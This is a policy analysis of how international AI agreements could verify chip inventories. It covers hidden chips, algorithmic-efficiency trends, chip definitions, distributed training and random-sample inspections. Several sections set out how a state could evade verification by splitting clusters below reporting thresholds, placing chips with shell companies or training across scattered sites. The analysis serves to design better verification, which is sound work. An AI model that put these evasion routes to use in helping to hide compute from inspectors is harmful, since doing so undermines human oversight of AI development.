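A government could try the same idea on a few companies before it negotiates with a rival. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. As a first step, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving outside customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would also like companies to publish the figures, but considers the auditing more important.

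Suppose a rule allows a company to use no more than 10% of its computing for AI research. A company declares 200,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for research. Auditors inspect every declared chip and confirm that the share is 10%. If the company also has 50,000 undeclared chips and uses all of them for research, the true share is 70,000 chips out of 250,000, or 28%.

The company could also cheat by declaring too many chips. If it claimed to own 300,000 and to use the extra 100,000 for customers, a 10% cap would allow it 30,000 chips for research instead of 20,000. Auditors therefore have to verify the total as well as the shares. Lifland reaches the same conclusion about hidden chips and applies it to nearly all pacing proposals, including those that do not mention computing. For example, if a company must wait for approval before it trains or internally uses a new model, auditors need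 to know that it is not using hidden chips to do so early.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that, even when the total is right, the split between training and other uses is weak evidence of whether a developer has followed more specific rules, so verifiers need evidence about individual computing jobs. This is a good reason to collect more than Lifland's categories, but verifiers still need an inventory, because records of individual jobs are also incomplete if some of the chips are missing.

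Current US bills would not supply that inventory. As Fist and colleagues describe it, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but neither duty covers chip holdings.

A government can audit its own companies more easily than it can verify another state's declaration, because it has legal powers over those companies. Baker and colleagues warn that a rival government could direct chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to support the same lie. Company disclosures would give auditors practice in counting chips at large sites, but much less practice in detecting such a coordinated deception.

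### Moving chips out of sight

If a baseline covers only large sites, cheaters know how small to build theirs. Suppose an agreement lists only sites with more than 5,000 chips. The imaginary country could divide the 100,000 undeclared chips in its warehouse among 25 buildings, with 4,000 in each, and none of the buildings would have to appear in the baseline. With good methods for distributed training, it could still use all the chips to train one model. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that training across many sites loses little efficiency, and they infer that verification has to cover small data centers too. Small sites are also harder to spot from outside.

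A size limit also makes discoveries harder to interpret. Krass observes that total bans are easier to verify than limits, because exceptions create ambiguous cases. If the limit is 5,000 chips, an inspector who finds 4,000 unlisted chips has found a server room that is legal on its own, and has to show that someone is operating it together with 24 others.

Baker and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting a large collection of chips under one organisation's control as a large cluster, even if it is spread over many places. The country would then have to declare all 25 buildings. Dispersal also means more landlords, technicians and power connections, any of which could expose the chips. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and chip tracking to remain effective when the clusters are small.

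Once inspectors have checked the baseline, a state can't hide chips by moving them out of a listed site, because the next count will fall short. The main danger is chips that a state spreads out before the cut-off date and new chips that never reach a listed site. Negotiators could reduce this danger by lowering the threshold for listing a site in later years, which they would probably have to do anyway as developers learn to get the same results from less computing. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for types of chip, starting with the most advanced and adding others later.

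Counting chips by who controls them works only if investigators can establish who that is. A state that prepares early could place its chips with 25 companies that appear unrelated. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies among the ways to evade financial checks. An inspector could then visit each company's building, count the chips correctly, and have no grounds for adding any of them to the baseline.

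## The case that a baseline will miss too many chips

Supporters of a partial baseline can tolerate missed chips as long as they are too few to matter. Sceptics answer that the number of chips that matters falls every year, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model on fewer chips.

Much of this argument comes from people who want an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider control of hardware a promising way to enforce one, and look for where it would fail first. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses similar reasoning to urge governments to start tracking chips now, before they decide whether to restrict AI.

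### Where enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Enforcers therefore have to prevent misuse of monitored chips, make sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find existing chips that nobody declared. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a solution would still work if far fewer chips were enough to break the agreement.

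Monitoring would work about as well if a violation took 100 chips instead of 100,000, because inspectors watch each chip. If cameras, power meters and checks of declared work leave doubts, the authorities can cut the power to the whole building. Enforcement would get more expensive, though, because more owners would have enough chips to break the rules.

Controls on new chips also remain effective because so few plants can make them. If a violation took only a few chips, stealing enough in transit would be easier, and a state might eventually build a secret factory for simpler chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the clusters inspectors would have to look for by then.

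The search for undeclared chips would probably miss many smaller clusters, which need fewer staff and less power and could plausibly fit in more buildings. The paper estimates that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody disguised them, but far fewer below that size. The baseline has to find these chips at the start, because monitoring covers only declared or discovered chips, and production controls cover only chips made after the controls begin.

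Existing proposals give the least attention to finding hidden chips. Across eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list fifteen kinds of policy for keeping monitored chips within the rules, eleven for controlling new chips, and eight for finding hidden ones. These counts are a crude measure, since one good search method could be worth more than several weak ones. They also stop short of recommending that researchers concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder.

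Barnett gives reasons to expect that some chips will stay hidden. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records. A government that expects restrictions may stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into its military data centers. Whether a secret training run is possible depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, even if they are a small share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of chips without a known owner at hundreds of thousands to millions.

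### A shrinking cluster

To find out how quickly algorithms improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted a simple relation:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share the same algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

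e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, a run of the same length would need about 1,700 a year later and 46 after three years. After a little more than three and a half years it would fit on 16 chips, the size limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

The sixfold figure is only a central estimate. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from no gain to 50× a year, depending on which Llama family they used. Other estimates are both lower and higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×, based on a 2024 study, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of roughly 3× to 4×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per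 Year* (2025) gets 16× or 60× from the same data, depending on the averaging method, and gives a final estimate of 20× that takes other studies into account.

| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Low end of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1,700 | 280 | 46 |
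| 10× | Epoch AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 20× | MIRI | 500 | 25 | 1 |

*All rows start from a run that needs 10,000 chips today and keep its length the same.*

The highest estimates come from a noisy method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation anyone had used to reach each of a dozen levels of capability, and the yearly gains range from 2× at one level to about 30,000× at another. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because of this spread, and suspected that developers tune newer models to the tests. The critic still forecast that the computation needed would fall about 13× in the following year.

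These high figures also describe developers who are catching up. Once a strong model exists, others can train smaller models on its output with far less computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training computation. If an agreement prevents anyone from training a dangerous model, a secret project would have no such model to learn from, so estimates of progress at the frontier are a better guide to how many chips the project would need. The higher figures still apply to capabilities that public models already have.

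A more serious doubt is whether small clusters benefit from new algorithms as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, but the researchers could account for less than 100× at small scale. They attribute most of the gap to innovations that help more as training runs get larger, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, a cheater with few chips gains less from new algorithms each year than the table suggests.

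However, the training runs in these experiments were tiny. According to Epoch AI, none used more than about 10^18 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about a minute at rated speed. Applying their results to the runs that worry inspectors means extrapolating across five or more orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calculates that the experiments imply a gain of about 2.2× a year at 10^23 FLOP, though this figure doesn't fully count better data or the extra training developers add at the end. At that rate, the 10,000-chip run would still need about 900 chips after three years, and it would take eight years to fit on 16. The threshold would still keep falling, but inspectors would have more than twice as long.

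The most recent evidence points to faster progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and credited most of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, as saying that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If so, estimates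 based on data up to 2025 are probably too low.

Once someone has trained a dangerous model, far fewer chips are enough to pose a threat. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no one knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. A baseline compiled after a dangerous model has been trained would therefore have to include clusters of a few chips.

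### Old chips and better algorithms

One reply to the sceptics is that hidden chips wear out and a state cannot replace them if new production is controlled, so inspectors need to search for them only once.

But chips wear out much more slowly than algorithms improve. Suppose that the imaginary country's 100,000 hidden chips fail at a rate of 10% a year, and that algorithms improve sixfold. After a year the country has 90,000 working chips, but each can do six times as much towards a given capability. The change in what the hidden stock can achieve is:

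0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Suppose also that, when the country joins, a dangerous training run would take a million chips four months. The hidden chips would need 40 months, giving others plenty of time to notice. But about 16 months after joining, better algorithms would let the surviving chips finish the same run in four months. Chip failures would outweigh this progress only if algorithms improved by less than about 11% a year, far below any of the central estimates.

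The falling threshold also means that one search may not be enough. Suppose a baseline covers sites of more than 5,000 chips, and a year later negotiators lower the limit to 800. States could legally leave out sites between those two sizes the first time, so they have to make new declarations, and inspectors have to search again for smaller targets. A single search is enough only if the first baseline covers the smallest cluster that will matter during the life of the agreement. This strengthens the case for the low limit that Scher and colleagues chose, despite the police work it requires.

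The reply also assumes that control of new chips works. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically feasible, but they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If a few thousand new chips a year escape control, the hidden stock in the example shrinks more slowly, and the new chips are faster than the ones they replace.

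### The price of hiding

Supporters can also point out that secrecy is expensive and risky. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out, and they say active concealment has not been studied enough.

This reply is strongest when a state joins, because a useful hidden cluster still has to be large. As the threshold falls, hiding a cluster gets easier. A state that needs 1,700 chips instead of 10,000 needs a smaller building, fewer staff and about a sixth of the electricity. If it already has a military data center that foreigners cannot enter, it may not need a new building.

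The risk of exposure deters a state only if exposure has consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't address the response. Barnett treats weak enforcement as a separate way for an agreement to fail, but expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would also be willing to act against cheaters.

### Slowing the fall

Governments could try to slow the threshold's fall by restricting research into better algorithms. Barnett thinks they would probably have to restrict it if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from 6× to 2×, it would take almost four years, rather than 16 months, before the imaginary country's hidden chips could finish the dangerous run in four months.

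A limit on computation might itself cause part of that slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in computation also drives algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues likewise suspect that much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from ever larger training runs. If so, a treaty that caps training would also cut off a main source of efficiency gains.

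Whitfill and colleagues use a model whose structure excludes a runaway in which AI keeps improving its own software without more computation. METR's findings at Anthropic show AI speeding up research while growth in training computation did not accelerate, though they do not show such a runaway. An agreement that lets existing models keep running would have to stop them from doing AI research.

Human researchers would be somewhat easier to supervise. Barnett suggests tracking them and interviewing them regularly, and notes that relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of a military data center may also keep them out of a classified laboratory. Restricting research is the reply that could help a baseline most,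 but it has the least evidence behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten evaluate each threshold at a single point in time and leave to future work how much research bans could slow its fall.

### What a count cannot show

The other main objection is that even a complete count of chips doesn't show what they are used for. At rated speed, the imaginary country's million declared chips would need about 17 minutes to perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and an inspector would count the same number of chips before and after.

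The missed chips would also be more dangerous if no one monitored how the declared chips were used. A state could test new algorithms on its declared chips and then use the results on its hidden ones. It would not need to move any hardware, and both the baseline and every later count would remain correct.

Inspectors need other methods to find out what chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors inside laboratories and data centers, where they could question staff and examine hardware. According to the article, this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to conceal. Less intrusive methods are still at the research stage. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access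 to the models or the equipment. The candidate methods ranged from cryptographic proofs to analog sensors.

If states do not trust any of these methods, they can switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett regards this as a last resort because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models, but it requires no new technology.

The objection is therefore a good reason to do more than count the chips, but inspectors still need the count, because they have to know where the chips are before they can install sensors, interview operators or confirm that the power is off.

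## Which chips to count, and how many matter

The imaginary country's chips have been easy to add up so far because each one is an H100-equivalent and nobody disputes that it belongs on the list. A real state owns many kinds of processor and must decide which to declare before it can count them.

### One chip, many jobs

A company can train a frontier model on a rack of accelerators, later use the same rack to run a chatbot, and then rent it to climate scientists. Video platforms use accelerators to recommend videos. Developers can also train models on gaming cards, data-center chips from several years ago, and processors that cloud companies design for their own use, such as Google's TPUs.

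An agreement could try to exempt harmless uses. The US export rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' remote access to American chips, has one such exemption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it covers computing for "commercial recommender systems", provided that the operator uses it only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and files a report. But a baseline with such exemptions could go out of date even if no chips move, because a chip's status can change when its use does. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed in a foreign data center may need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them differently.

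Inspectors would also have to work out what the chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

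A baseline is safer if it records what the hardware can do and leaves its use to a separate declaration. Scher and colleagues take this approach, and their draft covers any large enough set of chips that could be configured to train or run AI, whatever the owner does with it today.

### Definitions and their gaps

The simplest way to define which chips count is to list makers and models, since an inspector then only has to compare a chip's label with the list. But negotiators would have to amend the list whenever a company released a new chip, and they could easily overlook a processor that a cloud company builds only for its own use.

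A performance test covers new products automatically. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which Scher and colleagues borrow:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The TPP formula includes a 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) puts the main US threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower threshold of 1,600 for chips that also meet a second test, based on performance per square millimetre of silicon.

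Designers can also build chips that fall just below any published threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, which put it above the US limit for sales to China, so the company released a slightly slower version for Chinese buyers, the RTX 4090 D. Buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. It takes 53 chips with a TPP of 4,799 to match 16 H100s.

Large training runs need fast links between chips, so a definition could include how quickly a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. The first US rules, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of their value for AI work. A year later the US government dropped the link test.

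Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, matters most for running a model. To produce each word, the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory about a fifth faster. This makes it a good chip for running chatbots, although a test based on arithmetic speed classes it as weak. A test based on memory bandwidth would catch the H20 but miss chips with fast arithmetic and modest bandwidth.

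Negotiators could instead define chips by place and count every accelerator in a data center. This would exempt people who play games at home but include gaming cards installed in data centers. It would miss the same cards in a warehouse that isn't recognized as a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and say that whether anyone could use them to break an agreement still needs to be studied.

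Scher and colleagues apply their threshold to the combined capacity of a set of chips rather than to each chip. They cover a set if its total computing speed or total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Designers therefore gain little by making each chip slightly weaker to avoid the rule. The disadvantage is that inspectors have to consider weak chips too. For example, sixty top-end gaming computers in an internet café could qualify as a covered cluster, though the draft is presumably not meant to cover them.

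### Converting unlike chips

To add up different chips, an inspector divides each chip's rating by the H100's rating. The result depends on which rating the inspector uses. The table applies the two limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues to five chips, using the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by memory | Chips needed to exceed the draft's limit |
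|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 14 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 0.93 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 165 | 24 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 54 |

Fourteen H20s exceed the memory limit, although their combined arithmetic speed is only that of two H100s. Under a limit on speed alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s. A laboratory with two H200 servers also exceeds the memory limit, while one with two standard H100 servers is within it, although both have exactly 16 chips and the same speed.

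Numerical precision causes a larger problem. Chips can work with shorter numbers, which are less exact but quicker to process. On an H100, halving the length from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed, so the TPP stays the same. Newer chips break this pattern. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, notes in a discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Nvidia's Rubin generation is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For such a chip, the ratio between the two ratings is:

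4.4 × 8 / 16 = 2.2

Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed or by TPP. The two measures agree for the H100, but a state with 100,000 Rubin chips could declare more than twice as many H100-equivalents using 8-bit TPP as it could using 16-bit speed. Negotiators would have to choose one measure before anyone filed a declaration. If the parties later changed the formula, inspectors could redo the conversion from the chip models and counts in the declaration.

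The same difficulty arises with the gaming card on a smaller scale. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 165 trillion FLOP/s when it keeps running totals in 32-bit numbers and 330 trillion when it uses 16-bit numbers for them. The TPP of 5,300 is based on the higher figure, so the card counts as a third of an H100 instead of a sixth.

### Thresholds and training times

Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set numerical thresholds, and three of those include one for the speed of a cluster. Scher and colleagues want everything above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, from 10^18 FLOP/s. Above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, the US rule of November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to supply a data center that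 serves Chinese companies. That threshold equals 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,824. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750 H100s or H200s, which count the same because TPP does not measure memory.

To compare these lines, it helps to ask how long a cluster of each size would take to train a model. Suppose that each chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly above an H100, and that developers get 40% of the rated speed in practice:

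training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. They need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Line | Approximate number of chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
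| *A Narrow Path*: 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| US rule: 12 million TPP | 750 | 39 days | 1 year | 11 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*: 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| For comparison | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| US order of 2023, since revoked: 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The lines differ so much partly because they serve different purposes. The 2023 order was a reporting rule for very large clusters, and Ansari notes that it also required links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Miotti and Aguirre both want to regulate training runs from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit them above 10^27, but they differ on how long a cheater should have to wait. Besides the licensing lines, each proposal sets an absolute cap on cluster speed, at 10^19 FLOP/s for Miotti and 10^20 for Aguirre. A cluster at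 Miotti's cap would need about eight years for a prohibited run, and one at Aguirre's would need about 290 days.

The limit of 16 chips is very strict compared with the others for training a new model. It is looser for further training of existing models, which the draft by Scher and colleagues caps separately at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips could reach that cap in about six months without having to be in a monitored facility. They could reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the draft requires approval for new training runs, in 18 days. Detecting these smaller violations has to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and other evidence, because owners may lawfully keep that many chips unmonitored.

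### What a frontier model takes

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is well below what AI companies use now. The compute used to train those companies' models is a better guide to how many hidden chips a state would need to keep up with them. Companies usually keep this secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The pseudonymous author backslashN quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less", and reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

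A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, 1% of what the imaginary country declares, could therefore have trained most of these models within 290 days, and a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP in under three months. The 100,000 chips in the country's warehouse could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Kaplan gave his figure without a number format, and if Anthropic counted 8-bit operations, all of these times would be about half as long on H100s.

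backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Nesov is less sure, because it matters which models are dangerous. "Most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 chips for almost two and a half years, and that newer methods would bring a model of that level down to about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, and the disclosure has already led Nesov to revise another one. Nesov had put the training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing and now thinks 25,000 more likely.

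A secret project might also need more computing than Anthropic did. To match Anthropic's efficiency, it would have to know the company's methods or find equally good ones, and the figure for training a finished model excludes the experiments that led to it. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish still thinks that a regulatory line at 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a line of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers. A cluster at Aguirre's licensing line would need 290 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would need about a month.

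Kaplan's figure therefore lowers the number of chips that a baseline can miss and still be adequate. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues suggested a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips, based on the scale of frontier developers. Those developers own that many chips, but they use them to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models. If a state wanted only to reproduce one of their models, a threshold based on what companies own would be at least ten times too high. The computing needed for a given capability also keeps falling as algorithms improve.

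### Training across scattered sites

All these times are for chips that work as one cluster. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, the groups exchange updates to the model's numbers, called parameters. Suppose the model has 50 billion parameters, and each group takes ten seconds to compute a step and sends two bytes per parameter. Each exchange is then 100 gigabytes, which takes 800 seconds over a link of 1 gigabit per second, so the chips would be idle 99% of the time.

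Researchers at Google DeepMind showed a way around this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each group trains alone for many steps, 500 in their main experiment, before it exchanges anything. With eight groups, the method produced a model about as good as one trained in the ordinary way, using 500 times less communication. In the example above, the groups would compute for 5,000 seconds, then communicate for 800, so they would lose only about 14% of their time.

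The company Prime Intellect applied a version of this method over the public internet in late 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers spread over three continents. The machines spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. The run was small, though. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text, and the model saw about a trillion pieces:

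6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a seventeenth of the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and far below what any frontier model uses. It is good evidence that distributed training can work over slow links, but weaker evidence that a cheater could train a frontier model this way. The evidence is stronger for large sites with fast private links. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and a state could connect its own sites in the same way.

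These results weaken any definition that depends on link speed. A gigabit connection is far below the 25 gigabits per second in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so that test alone would treat the groups in the example as separate. About 60 sets of 16 chips could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a month if they lost no time to communication. The draft still counts them as one cluster because they are networked to work together, but inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were doing. The US rule similarly adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource. Ansari reports that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several cloud providers, which also makes monitoring harder.

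The memory limit helps here because a method like DiLoCo requires each group to hold the whole model and the working data for training it, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. A set at the limit has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 80 billion parameters. The 50-billion-parameter model fits, but a 200-billion-parameter model would need 3,200 gigabytes. A cheater could split the larger model among several sets, but those sets would have to exchange data during every step, which is much harder to do efficiently over slow links.

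## Checking that declared chips are present and genuine

Once negotiators agree on which chips count, a state can file its list and inspectors can start to check it. They must check that each declared chip is at the declared site and that it is a working chip of the right model, not an empty case with a convincing label. Inspectors can find any large discrepancy by examining a few hundred chips chosen at random, which is much faster than examining all 1,000,000 of the imaginary country's chips.

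The closest existing practice is the export check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, inspects foreign buyers to see whether American chips are still at the locations listed in the paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald describe how BIS or private auditors could do this at data centers, and treaty inspectors could copy most of the steps.

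### Before the visit

The operator first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, and logs of the chips that have arrived and left. Inspectors use these to work out what they should see. If a site declares 20,000 H100s in standard eight-chip servers, the rack map should show 2,500 servers and the logs should show them arriving. Avellar and Grunewald would also make the operator name everyone who will accompany the inspectors and supply their credentials.

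Today's export records are a poor substitute for such an inventory. They show BIS how many chips were shipped to a buyer over the years, which may differ from the number now in the building. General US record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but BIS does require them from one group of approved operators, the Data Center Validated End Users, who also report twice a year. Even a rough count gives inspectors good reason to investigate if it suggests that the buyer received more chips than the building can hold.

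The paperwork can arrive weeks before the visit, but the operator should learn the date as late as possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes inspections for which the IAEA had to give 24 hours' notice under its standard agreements. States that sign an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement with the agency, accept two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours would leave an operator little time to fill empty racks with servers borrowed from another site.

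### Closing the exits and counting

Before they count anything, inspectors put people or cameras at every exit, including the loading dock. Otherwise staff could wheel servers from a room inspectors have counted into one they have not. The machines can keep running, because inspectors only need to stop hardware from leaving. An accelerator fits in a backpack, so they have to search bags as well as trucks.

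Inspectors first count the racks and servers. At a site with 20,000 chips, they would count 2,500 H100 servers, or about 280 racks if the operator uses Nvidia's 72-chip systems. They compare the result with the rack map and walk through the building with its plans to check that no room is missing.

Counting the servers at a site can reveal that there are too few, but it can't confirm that the declared chips are present, because a closed server may hold older chips than the operator declared, or none. Inspectors therefore have to open some of the servers, and they learn the most about the rest if they choose which ones to open at random.

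### How many chips to examine

The inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. They should make the draw after they have closed the exits, so that the operator cannot prepare the right servers in advance. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^n

N is the number of chips on the list, m is the number that are missing or fake, and n is the number that inspectors examine. Each draw has a chance m/N of picking a missing or fake chip and a chance 1 − m/N of picking a good one. The chance that all n draws pick good chips is therefore (1 − m/N)^n, and the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − m/N)^n. This formula is approximate because it allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. Real inspectors would not do so, which makes them slightly more likely to find a missing or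 fake chip.

If 10,000 of the imaginary country's chips are missing, 300 checks give:

1 − (1 − 10,000/1,000,000)^300 = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

| Missing chips | Share of the list | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | about 30 | fewer than 1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 600 |

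As a rule of thumb, the inspectors need 3 × N/m checks, where N is the number of declared chips and m is the number missing. The number of checks therefore depends only on the share of chips that are missing. If a country declared 10 million chips and 100,000 were missing, the inspectors would need about 300 checks.

These checks require only modest work. If each takes half an hour, 300 checks would take three hours at each of the 50 sites, and 3,000 would take about 30 hours at each. If a state removed 10,000 chips from its declared sites, enough to have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models within 290 days, inspectors would therefore probably detect the removal on the first day. If the chips were still missing when inspectors drew a second sample of 300, the state's chance of escaping detection both times would be about one in 400.

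Sampling is a poor way to detect that a very small number of chips is missing. Scher and colleagues want to control any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so even 17 missing chips could matter. To have a 95% chance of noticing that many missing, inspectors would have to examine about 160,000 of the million chips. They would do better to monitor the exits and follow up on every chip that leaves.

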